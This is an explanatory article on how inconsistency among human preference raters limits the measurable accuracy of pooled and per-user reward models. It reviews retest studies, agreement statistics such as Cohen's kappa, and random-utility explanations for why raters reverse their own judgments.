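# Rater self-consistency as a limit on measured per-user preference accuracy

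## Predicting one person's choices from noisy answers

Rater self-consistency is how often a person who judges AI outputs gives the same judgment on seeing the same material again. Raters may be paid crowdworkers, domain experts or ordinary chatbot users, and developers use their judgments to train and test language models. A rater who preferred one of two answers on Monday sometimes prefers the other on Thursday, although the text is the same. This limits how well anyone can predict a particular person's choices, because some of the choices that the prediction has to match would be different on another day.

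The limit matters most for personalization, which fits a model to an individual. Researchers often report accuracy gains of only a few percentage points, which may be a small part of the possible improvement or nearly all of it.

### How preferences become data

Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences where nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly.

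Preference data usually consists of comparisons, in which a rater sees one prompt with two responses and chooses between them. Choosing is easier than grading. A rater may be unsure whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but still confidently pick the better of two. A label is the choice a rater records on one occasion.

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a group from Cambridge, Stanford and other universities recruited people through the crowdwork site Prolific for a task of about half an hour. Participants supplied recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts, a personal profile and events from the past month. For each query, a language model wrote two responses, one with access to nine entries from the participant's stored memories and one without. The participant compared them side by side on a five-point scale from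 "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". After quality checks, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people, including 148 ties. Anyone using these judgments has to decide how to treat the ties and whether a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The researchers also ran a retest, which is unusual, by asking ten participants to judge 75 comparisons again three days later with their earlier answers hidden.

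Other labels start out as ratings. PRISM, a dataset often used in personalization research, contains 1,500 people's judgments of responses in their own conversations with language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). It links every rating to a pseudonymous ID, so researchers can follow one person across many judgments. Participants rated up to four responses to their opening message on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) turned these ratings into comparisons by pairing every response in a turn with every other and dropping pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. Four ratings make six comparisons, and each response appears in three of them, so one careless rating can distort three labels.

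A comparison usually gets one label, given on one occasion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that most comparisons in the Reddit TL;DR data, where people choose between two summaries of a post, have a single labeler. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two domain experts label each comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one of the four annotations, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per comparison, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses both datasets to study disagreement among annotators. But each annotator in these datasets answers a comparison only once, so the data don't show whether any of them would give the same answer a week later.

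### Pooled and per-user reward models

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the scores of two responses. The probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

When responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a probability of one half that the rater will choose A, and this probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Training raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score on its own means little. Researchers therefore test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and count how often the rater chose the higher-scoring response.

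The formula has no term for who is choosing, so a reward model of this kind, called a pooled model, gives every rater the same prediction for a comparison. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of an audience prefer one response and 49% the other. If the model always picks the majority's favourite, 49% of people always get the response they like less. If it picks at random in proportion to the votes, everyone gets the response they like less about half the time.

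A per-user model's prediction depends on which rater is choosing. In Barreto and colleagues' model, a shared network turns each response into a list of numeric features, and each person has their own weight for each feature. The weighted sum is that person's score for the response. For a new person, the researchers freeze the network and fit only the weights, which took about 30 comparisons in their experiments with simulated users. Ryan and colleagues leave the network unchanged and have a language model infer a written persona from a person's past choices, then add that persona to the prompt.

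Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation from it. Setting the deviations to zero gives a pooled model, and the per-user gain is the difference in accuracy between the per-user and pooled models on the same labels. They also score a person's labels with the weights of a different user chosen at random. If those weights do equally well, the personal part has captured nothing about that person.

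Per-user accuracy is the share of a person's held-out labels (those kept out of training) that the model predicts correctly. Few people supply many labels. In the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues assembled, the median user has 7 comparisons in the data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, and 22 in the data from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 15 held-out comparisons per PRISM user, and for a user with 15, a single label changes accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Published figures therefore average over many users. Averaging reduces the noise from small samples, but it doesn't correct for a person's tendency to answer differently on another day, which lowers the expected score of every user it affects.

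### A user who picks A eight times in ten

Suppose a user compares the same two responses many times, without remembering earlier choices, and picks A 80% of the time. The user's choice probability, $p$, is 0.8. A dataset records only one of these choices, so the label is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

A model that always answers A is right 80% of the time, and one that always answers B is right 20% of the time. A model that imitates the user by randomly answering A 80% of the time is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Any other mixture of A and B also has an accuracy between 20% and 80%, so no model can beat the one that always answers A. The accuracy ceiling for this comparison, meaning the highest expected accuracy any model can reach against a single noisy label, is therefore 80%. This assumes that the model has no information about the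 occasion. If the user picked B only when tired, a model that knew the time of day could do better.

The 68% is also the chance that two of the user's own answers match, so in this example the best model predicts the user's next answer better than the user's previous answer does. The general formula for the limit uses this relation.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent a user who chooses one response over another 80% of the time by giving the two responses a score difference of about 1.39. But accuracy requires the model to predict a single answer, and researchers who use it can mistakenly treat every mismatch as a model error. Even a model with exactly the right probability for this user gets one label in five wrong on average.

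How much rater inconsistency limits measured accuracy depends on how a study defines a label. Ryan and colleagues define it as the sign of the difference between two hidden scores, so the label is A if the user's score for A is higher. Under that definition a perfect model reaches 100%, although they also call a single choice an uncertain observation of the user's true preference. Barreto and colleagues define a label as one random draw from the user's choice probability, so even a perfect model can mispredict labels when that probability is neither 0 nor 1. Their main experiments, though, use simulated users who follow fixed rules. Eldagla and colleagues also tested their method on simulated users, whose true preferences predicted every held-out label (an accuracy of 1.0000), which is not guaranteed for real people.

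The same caution applies to benchmarks that present a near-perfect score as the target. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward model scores at most 76% in every domain, while the benchmark's "oracle" scores close to 100%. That gap is room for improvement only if collecting the labels again would give the same results.

### Agreement with others, with oneself and with a model

The word "agreement" often refers to different quantities in work on noisy labels. Between-rater agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. Self-agreement (also called intra-rater or test-retest agreement) is the share of retested comparisons on which one rater gives the same label both times. Accuracy is also a form of agreement, between a model's prediction and a rater's label.

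Between-rater agreement is the easiest kind of agreement to collect and the most widely reported, but it is a poor guide to personalization because one label per person can't distinguish stable differences in preference from noise. Suppose two people each label a comparison once, and one picks A and the other B. If the first reliably prefers A and the second reliably prefers B, a per-user model could serve both. If neither has a firm preference, their answers might have been reversed on another day, and the comparison has no stable preference for a model to learn from either person.

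Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement between raters noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when it comes from different beliefs and experiences. They advise keeping the disagreement in subjective tasks, but warn that some of it will be noise even there. The statistics they recommend, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for chance agreement, which is 50% when two people guess between two options. They use these statistics to compare different raters, which measures the amount of disagreement but not its cause. A retest gives direct evidence about the cause, because when a person contradicts their own earlier answer, the disagreement can't come from a difference between people.

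Agreement between raters can be much lower than each rater's consistency with themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but every repeated rating fell within one point of the same annotator's first. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference. Still, finding that people differ from each other but are fairly consistent themselves should encourage anyone building per-user models.

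Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the field has taken stable preferences for granted, and that researchers should ask whether a person has a stable preference before fitting a reward model to them. They accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect solid preferences, and they do not claim that raters usually lack them. Their concern is with contested and value-laden prompts, where people also differ most and personalization has the most to offer.

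Researchers have also begun to compare models against human self-agreement. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had GPT-4o simulate each of them in the same experiment. The simulated participants roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the models under test, but on individual judgments they fell far below a baseline based on the humans' own consistency. That baseline is a fairer standard than 100%, but it can be lower than the accuracy ceiling, as it is for the user with 68% self-agreement and an 80% ceiling.

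### Could the labels have shown the gain?

The problem is older than language models. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same questions on several political issues were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. He concluded that many respondents had no settled attitude to report, and Ghafouri and colleagues build on that conclusion. Researchers on recommender systems have asked users to rate the same films again, and some call the resulting limit on prediction the "magic barrier". Neuroscientists present the same stimulus repeatedly and estimate a "noise ceiling", the best score any model of the brain's response could achieve given how much the response varies between repetitions.

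The question has become important for language models because the reported gains from personalization are small. Ryan and colleagues used personas to raise a language model judge's accuracy by 4.4 points on Chatbot Arena, where each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four points. Eldagla and colleagues found that removing the personal part of their model changed its accuracy on Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, by less than a tenth of a point. Kirk and colleagues measured which model people liked better rather than how well a model predicted their preferences, and also found that adapting to individuals added only marginally to training on everyone's preferences together.

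When a personalized model scores only a few points higher than a pooled one, or no higher at all, people's preferences may differ little, the method may be weak, or the labels may be too unstable to show a larger difference.

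## How often raters reverse their own judgments

Few researchers have retested people's preferences between AI responses. In one small study, raters preferred the same response both times on about two-thirds of comparisons. Most of the other evidence comes from tasks such as deciding whether a text is hateful, in which crowdworkers contradict about a quarter of their earlier answers.

### Choosing between two chatbot answers, three days apart

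*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested participants on pairs of responses selected for being different. For each query, one model chosen at random from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote a response with the participant's memories and another without them. A language model then judged how much the two responses differed in substance and how far the memories accounted for the difference. The researchers kept the 15 highest-ranking pairs for each participant. Near-identical responses would probably have led to more reversals.

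The instructions told participants to judge only by which response they would prefer to receive. One participant had asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings. The response without memories gave reasons for each option and asked which films the participant meant. The response with memories recommended one film per evening, partly because the participant usually relaxes by watching TV, and the participant rated it "slightly better". Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day and rated a general schedule "much better" than one arranged around noon, their most productive time.

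In the retest three days later, the ten returning participants preferred the same response as before in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated strong initial preferences more often than weak ones.

| First answer | Comparisons repeated | Same response preferred again | Self-agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 34 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 17 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
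| All | 75 | 51 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, which treat every comparison as independent. Ten people supplied all 75 comparisons, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. One careless participant could have lowered the overall rate by several points.

The Bradley–Terry model implies fewer reversals when two scores are further apart, so it makes sense that strong preferences are more stable. But the sample is too small to say how much more stable. If strength made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 73.9% and 58.6% would appear by chance about one time in six.

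The overall figure also depends on the mix of strong and weak preferences. Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated comparisons but only 43% of the main data (291 of 673). With the main data's mix, the same self-agreement rates for strong and weak preferences would give an overall rate of about 65%.

Ties, which the five-point scale allowed, matter more. The researchers counted a comparison as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response in both sessions. All 75 first answers were preferences, so a participant who chose A on the first day and "about the same" three days later counted as inconsistent, just like one who switched to B. The published counts don't separate the two cases, but 18% of judgments in the main data were ties. If ties were as common in the second session, they would account for about 13 of the 24 mismatches, and participants would have preferred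 the same response in 51 of the other 62 comparisons, or 82%. Self-agreement could therefore be well above 68% when people have to pick a side.

Because slight preferences were so unstable on retest, the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" comparisons when they evaluated their reward model. For each comparison, the model combines twelve features of the two responses and the retrieved memories, such as which response has more headings, which is longer and how relevant the memories are to the query, using the same weights for everyone. The researchers tested it on participants whose labels they had kept out of training, so its only information about a person's taste came from the memories.

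The model predicted 72.8% of the labels correctly. Always choosing the response without memories would have scored 55.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 58.1% when asked directly which response the user would prefer. Without the three memory-related features, the model's accuracy fell to 67.0%, or about 17 fewer correct predictions.

The paper describes the model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% retest rate, which suggests that the model has little room left to improve. The retest is weak evidence for this because it covers only 46 comparisons by ten people, so the true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower. The retest may also have counted some second-session ties as inconsistent, whereas the model's 291 test comparisons contain no ties.

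Even an exact self-agreement rate would not cap the model's accuracy, as shown by the earlier example of a user with 68% self-agreement and an 80% ceiling. The memory-aware model's accuracy also varied within the test set, reaching 82.2% on the 45 comparisons whose responses came from Claude Opus 5 and 88.8% on the quarter of comparisons where the model was most confident. Such scores are possible because a self-agreement rate averages over comparisons on which people are nearly certain and others on which they hardly care.

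### Rating the similarity of two answers

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated pairs for similarity rather than preference. They gave each pair one overall rating in the first round. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, such as layout and wording.

In each round, every rater saw three of their pairs a second time with the two responses swapped. Across the eight raters, this gave 24 repeats of each kind of rating. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of the 24 for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

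Two raters' overall scores were within one point of each other in 78.1% of cases, compared with 100% for a rater's own two scores. Judgments of meaning had the lowest chance-corrected agreement between raters but the most exact repeats.

However, the test was easier than the one in the memory study. The researchers describe the delay as substantial, but the guaranteed gap was only 12 other items within the same round, and the whole study took about an hour. Some raters may have remembered their earlier answers. Similarity also doesn't depend on which response comes first, so swapping the two left the right answer unchanged. In a preference task, by contrast, a rater who tends to favour the response on the left would reveal this by choosing the other response after a swap.

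Some work reports "human consistency" without retesting anyone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured a human baseline for the consistency of language models used as judges. It showed each pair of answers in both orders but gave the two orders to different people, so that nobody could answer from memory. A mismatch could therefore come from two people with different tastes, which makes the result a form of between-rater agreement. Retesting the same person after a long enough interval would also have reduced the effect of memory.

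### Labelling offensive language, sentiment and meaning

Retests are rare across language research. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics, and found 56 that reported self-agreement. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, mostly people's judgments of translation quality. The search dates from September 2022, so it misses later papers.

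Fifteen of the 56 papers include too little information to tell how long raters waited before seeing an item again. Most of the others repeated items in the same session. Researchers usually gave quality control as the reason for retesting, and none suggested that a rater's inconsistency might be valid or informative in itself.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues then ran their own retest. They recruited 30 crowdworkers in the United States, of whom 16 completed every task twice, two weeks apart. The workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks:

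- whether a text is offensive
- whether its sentiment is positive, negative or objective
- whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
- whether an expression in a text refers to something

On average, workers gave the same label both times for 74.2% of items. The rate ranged from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for the reference task. The results did not show the split the researchers had expected, in which the offensiveness and sentiment tasks would be more subjective than the other two, with less agreement between people but more stable individual answers.

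These rates come from items chosen because earlier annotators disagreed on them, so they probably understate self-agreement on ordinary items. Contested items are the relevant ones for personalization, though. Two different workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time, only 7.5 points below the rate at which one worker repeated their own label. If the workers had held firm but different views, this gap would have been much larger, so much of the apparent disagreement between people could come from individuals changing their own answers.

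The researchers also sorted items by how much workers agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. On only 14.5% of items, workers tended to disagree with each other but stay consistent with themselves, which the researchers took as a sign of real differences in perspective. On 36.5%, both kinds of agreement were low, which they took to mean that the item was ambiguous or difficult. They then asked two language researchers to label the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed with each other, and their labels did not significantly predict either kind of agreement, so the researchers concluded that they had failed to validate their interpretation. The percentages still show how often people's labels were unstable, but the reasons remain uncertain.

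A retest of hate-speech labels gave nearly the same overall rate. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked native German speakers fluent in English to decide whether each of 96 texts, half in German and half in English, was hateful. Two to eight weeks later, the participants labelled the texts again, with half of them now in the other language. The reported results cover the 22 of 28 returning participants who passed every attention check, each a clear-cut example of hateful language.

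These participants repeated their label for 74.5% of texts. They were slightly less consistent when a text appeared in the same language both times (72.3%) than when its language changed (76.9%). The researchers had expected the reverse, since people tend to find swearing and slurs milder in a second language. They suspect that 96 texts were too few to separate the effect of language from other influences. Translation can't explain the inconsistency, because participants were no more consistent when the language stayed the same.

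Individual self-agreement rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%, so even the most consistent participant contradicted about one earlier answer in twelve. Guessing between two options would give a rate of about 50%, so the 20.0% rate suggests that this participant systematically reversed their answers, perhaps after confusing the two options, whose order the researchers shuffled. Excluding this participant would raise the average to about 77%.

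The participants were more consistent as a group than individually. The majority label for a text was the same in both rounds 88.4% of the time, because individual reversals partly cancel out. Developers can therefore get more consistent labels by combining several raters' judgments, but this hides the individual preferences that a per-user model is supposed to learn.

Participants tended to contradict themselves on the same texts on which they disagreed with each other. The correlation between self-agreement and agreement with other participants was 0.62, which supports Ghafouri and colleagues' concern about contested prompts.

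Expertise doesn't guarantee stable labels either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's three readings of each of three Sumerian myths, made five weeks to ten months apart. Each time, the expert divided the text into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its function in the story, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". The expert divided the texts in similar places each time but often gave the same passage a different label, despite having devised the labelling scheme.

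In the Gudea Cylinders, the only one of the three texts with enough label changes to test, the expert's new label matched that of a neighbouring passage 60% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The expert seems to have placed the same developments in the story slightly earlier or later, which a simple count of mismatches treats as noise. This is one reader and an unusual task, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbot users change their minds. But it suggests that one person can be consistent on one question about a text and inconsistent on another.

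### Correcting for chance agreement

Two answers can match by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, $P_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chance term, $P_e$, depends on how often the raters use each label. If they use two labels equally often, $P_e$ is 50%, and 75% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

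The formula is the same for two raters as for one rater's two sets of answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, mostly to train a system that predicts which research report people prefer. Pairs of experts gave the same label 71.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.412, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. But that figure measures agreement between raters who each judged a comparison once, so it can't set a limit for a per-user model.

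When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be very low even when raters almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use a remembered preference, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but kappa was 0, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

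Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which explains how the two retests with crowdworkers can have almost the same raw self-agreement and very different kappas. The hate-speech retest had 74.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.49, which implies that chance would produce matches about half the time. The four-task retest had 74.2% agreement and an average kappa of 0.23, probably because many workers used one label much more than the others. Of the four tasks, the reference task had the highest raw self-agreement, but its kappa of 0.22 was lower than the offensiveness task's.

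Kappa is useful for comparing tasks, but raw self-agreement is the better starting point for an accuracy ceiling because, like accuracy, it doesn't correct for chance. Both measures fully count matches on a common label, whether a model predicts that label correctly or a rater gives it twice.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The table gives raw self-agreement and kappa for each retest, with a dash where the researchers did not report a figure.

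| Retest | Judgment | Raters and items | Interval | Options | Self-agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred AI response | 10 raters, 75 comparisons in total | 3 days | Five, including a tie; scored by side | 68.0% | – |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Overall similarity of AI responses | 8 raters, 24 repeats in total | At least 12 items | Five; scored by exact match | 66.7% | – |
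| *Consistency is Key* | Offensive language | 16 raters, 50 items | 2 weeks | Two | 74.4% | 0.27 |
| *Consistency is Key* | Sentiment | 16 raters, 50 items | 2 weeks | Three | 69.2% | 0.17 |
| *Consistency is Key* | Relation between sentences | 16 raters, 50 items | 2 weeks | Three | 72.6% | 0.28 |
| *Consistency is Key* | Reference | 16 raters, 50 items | 2 weeks | Two | 80.5% | 0.22 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Hate speech | 22 raters, 96 texts | 2–8 weeks | Two | 74.5% | 0.49 |
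| Shvets | Function of a passage | 1 expert, 3 texts | 5 weeks to 10 months | Seven | – | 0.17–0.29 |

Most of the raw rates are between two-thirds and four-fifths, but the tests differ in difficulty. The first two rows are almost equal, although raters had to repeat an exact score out of five in the similarity task and only had to pick the same side in the preference task. If people spread their answers evenly, they would match by chance about 20% of the time in the similarity task and about 50% in the preference task, and kappa would be about 0.58 and 0.36 respectively. That assumption is crude, because raters seldom use all the options equally and the preference task also allowed ties, but the difference in kappa shows how much the scoring rule matters.

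Longer intervals generally lower self-agreement, as raters forget what they answered. *Consistency is Key* reviews two earlier experiments. In one, people matched the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, and their consistency fell steadily between retests at one week, two weeks and one month. In the other, raters rescored items after a few minutes to a few days, and they too became less consistent with time. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline between two and eight weeks in the hate-speech data, though they had few data points. If preferences between AI responses behave in the same way, the three-day interval in the memory study may have been too short for agreement to reach its lowest level. The short interval could therefore have raised the 68.0% figure, even if the treatment of ties lowered it.

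The choice of items can also raise or lower the reversal rate. The four-task retest used items that annotators had already disagreed on, while the memory study used responses that differed substantially. Neither set is a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so a rate from one dataset is a poor estimate for another, especially if the second includes many pairs of responses that are almost equally good.

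People who complete a retest may differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more careful or have more time. Only 10 participants in the memory study came back, and 14 of the 30 crowdworkers in the four-task study did not finish both rounds. In the hate-speech retest, excluding participants who failed attention checks made little difference to the rates.

Raters also differ in how consistent they are, which matters when a model has to predict one person at a time. In the hate-speech retest, the standard deviation of self-agreement across people was 15.7 points. The memory study has too few repeats per person to estimate anyone's rate reliably. If chatbot users vary as much as the hate-speech raters, an accuracy ceiling based on average self-agreement would be too low for the most consistent users and too high for the least consistent.

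## Why the same rater answers differently

A rater may reverse an earlier choice because of a misclick, a change of mind or not caring much either way. A retest records all of these as the same mismatch, but they don't all limit a model's accuracy. A reversal that no model could have predicted lowers the accuracy ceiling for every model, while one that is predictable from the date, the order of the responses or the rater's recent choices lowers it only for models without that information.

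For this purpose, noise is any variation in a person's choices that the model can't predict, whether or not it comes from a mistake.

### Near-indifference and random utility

Close choices flip most often, and random-utility models explain why. They assume that a person attaches a stable value to each response, $v_A$ and $v_B$, and that a random amount, $\varepsilon_A$ or $\varepsilon_B$, raises or lowers that value on each occasion. The rater picks A when $v_A + \varepsilon_A > v_B + \varepsilon_B$. Writing $\Delta = v_A - v_B$ for the gap in stable value, the choice probability is

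$$p = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < \Delta) = F(\Delta),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two random amounts. If that difference follows the standard logistic distribution, $F$ is the function $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a rater chooses A over B with probability $p$ and answers twice, with new random amounts drawn each time. The rater can choose A then B, or B then A, so the two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$.

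| Gap in value ($\Delta$) | Choice probability ($p$) | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

The chance of a reversal falls slowly at first as a preference gets stronger. A rater who picks A 73% of the time prefers A but still changes their answer in about two retests out of five, so frequent reversals don't show that a rater has no preference.

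Reversals of this kind count fully as noise, since no amount of data about the rater would reveal the random variation in their judgment on a given day. Someone who barely prefers A loses little by getting B, but a wrong prediction about that choice lowers measured accuracy as much as a mistake on a comparison the person cares about.

Noise in test labels lowers measured accuracy more than noise in training labels does. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped 30% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses. A small reward model trained on the altered set was only 4.5 points less accurate on an unchanged test set, because random errors partly cancel out over 160,800 comparisons. Errors in test labels don't cancel in this way, because each one counts against a model that predicted the rater's usual choice.

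Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps did much more damage in Wu's experiment than swapping a random 30%. Raters do reverse most often on close comparisons, but the experiment was unrealistic because it reversed every label in that group. An indifferent rater would choose at random, leaving about half the labels unchanged.

### Slips of attention, order and layout

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research that splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's lasting tendencies, and whatever varies between occasions, such as tiredness, distraction or hunger. In their illustration, a rater marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one trial and false on the next. Difficulty and lasting tendencies are the same on both trials, so the change must come from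 something that varied between them. A difficult item can still make reversals more common, because a smaller disturbance is enough to change the answer.

If a task has one right answer, a rater's lasting tendency to answer differently is an error, but a per-user model should learn that tendency. Chew and colleagues extend their framework to tasks in which the true label differs between people. The third part remains noise in both the original framework and the extension.

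Slips leave a different pattern from near-indifference. Suppose a rater stops paying attention on a share $\lambda$ of comparisons and guesses. The choice probability becomes

$$p = (1-\lambda)F(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 10%, $p$ cannot exceed 95%, so the rater reverses at least 9.5% of the time even when one response is far better. Near-indifference would cause almost no reversals on such comparisons. Researchers can therefore estimate the rate of slips by repeating a few comparisons with an obvious answer.

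Ghafouri and colleagues found probable slips in PRISM. In one case, the chatbot had only repeated the user's message, and the same rater scored this failure 47 out of 100 once and 1 another time. Slips lower the ceiling on measured accuracy because a model can't predict them, but better data collection can reduce them. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and splitting long tasks into small chunks to limit fatigue. A ceiling estimated from tired raters would therefore be too low for labels they gave when fresh.

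Order effects are more regular. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

A position effect can make a rater look more or less consistent, depending on whether the retest shows the responses in the same order. Suppose a rater values two responses equally, but appearing on the left adds 1.39 to a response's value, so the rater picks the left one 80% of the time. The rater will choose the same response twice 68% of the time if the retest keeps the order, and 32% of the time if it swaps the sides.

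A model given only the two texts can't predict the effect of the order in which the rater saw them, so that effect counts as noise for the model. A model also given the order would be right 80% of the time without learning anything about the rater's taste. Shuffling the order and hiding it from the model lowers the maximum accuracy but makes the score easier to interpret.

The same rater may also answer differently depending on how a study asks for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point to classic experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. This affects datasets such as PRISM, where researchers turn ratings into comparisons. If ratings and choices differ systematically, a model could predict PRISM's labels very well and still mispredict what the same people would choose side by side. The mismatch would not lower the maximum accuracy on PRISM itself, because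 its training and test labels are collected the same way.

### Unstable opinions or vague questions

Some raters may have had no preference until someone asked for one. Survey researchers have argued over this since Converse's 1964 study, which used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

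Converse also found that a person's first answer predicted their third as well as their second answer did. If opinions had changed gradually, answers four years apart would have been less alike than answers two years apart. He concluded that on some questions the public consists of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one whose answers are effectively random. This model almost perfectly fitted one question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds.

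Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the same instability to vague questions and answer options. He used a model to estimate how much error this vagueness causes, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and concluded that vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency. On this view, a person with a steady position can give different answers because it is unclear exactly which position each answer represents.

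Both accounts can fit the same figures, as a simplified example shows. If 65% of people repeat their answer, Converse's two groups would be 30% with fixed opinions and 70% who guess, since $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Alternatively, every respondent could have a settled leaning and give the matching answer about 77% of the time, since $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$. The accuracy ceiling would be 65% under the first account and about 77% under the second.

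Asking more often helps to answer some questions but not others. With only two interviews, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note, nobody can tell a lasting change of attitude from a random fluctuation. With three, it becomes possible under some assumptions. Suppose each interview measures opinions with the same reliability $R$, errors in different interviews are independent, and true opinions in successive interviews have correlations $s_{12}$ and $s_{23}$. If any change in the second period is unrelated to earlier opinions, the correlations between answers are

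$$r_{12} = R\,s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = R\,s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = R\,s_{12}s_{23},$$

and therefore $R = r_{12}r_{23}/r_{13}$.

If all three correlations are 0.4, then $R$ is 0.4 and both stabilities are 1, so the answers are unreliable but the opinions haven't changed. If the correlation between the first and third interviews is only 0.2 and the other two are still 0.4, then $R$ is 0.8 and each stability is 0.5, so the answers are fairly reliable and the opinions have shifted. Zaller and Feldman report that surveys with three and five interviews strongly suggest almost all the instability is random. The method assumes that errors are independent, which would be false if people remembered their earlier answers. That is a greater danger when a chatbot study repeats a comparison after three days than when a political survey returns after two years.

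Three interviews still can't show whether the random answers come from people without opinions. In the simplified example, 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times under either account. With four interviews, 38.8% would give the same answer every time under Converse's account and 36.1% under the alternative. Detecting that difference would take more than a thousand respondents, and real populations would probably fit a mixture of the two accounts.

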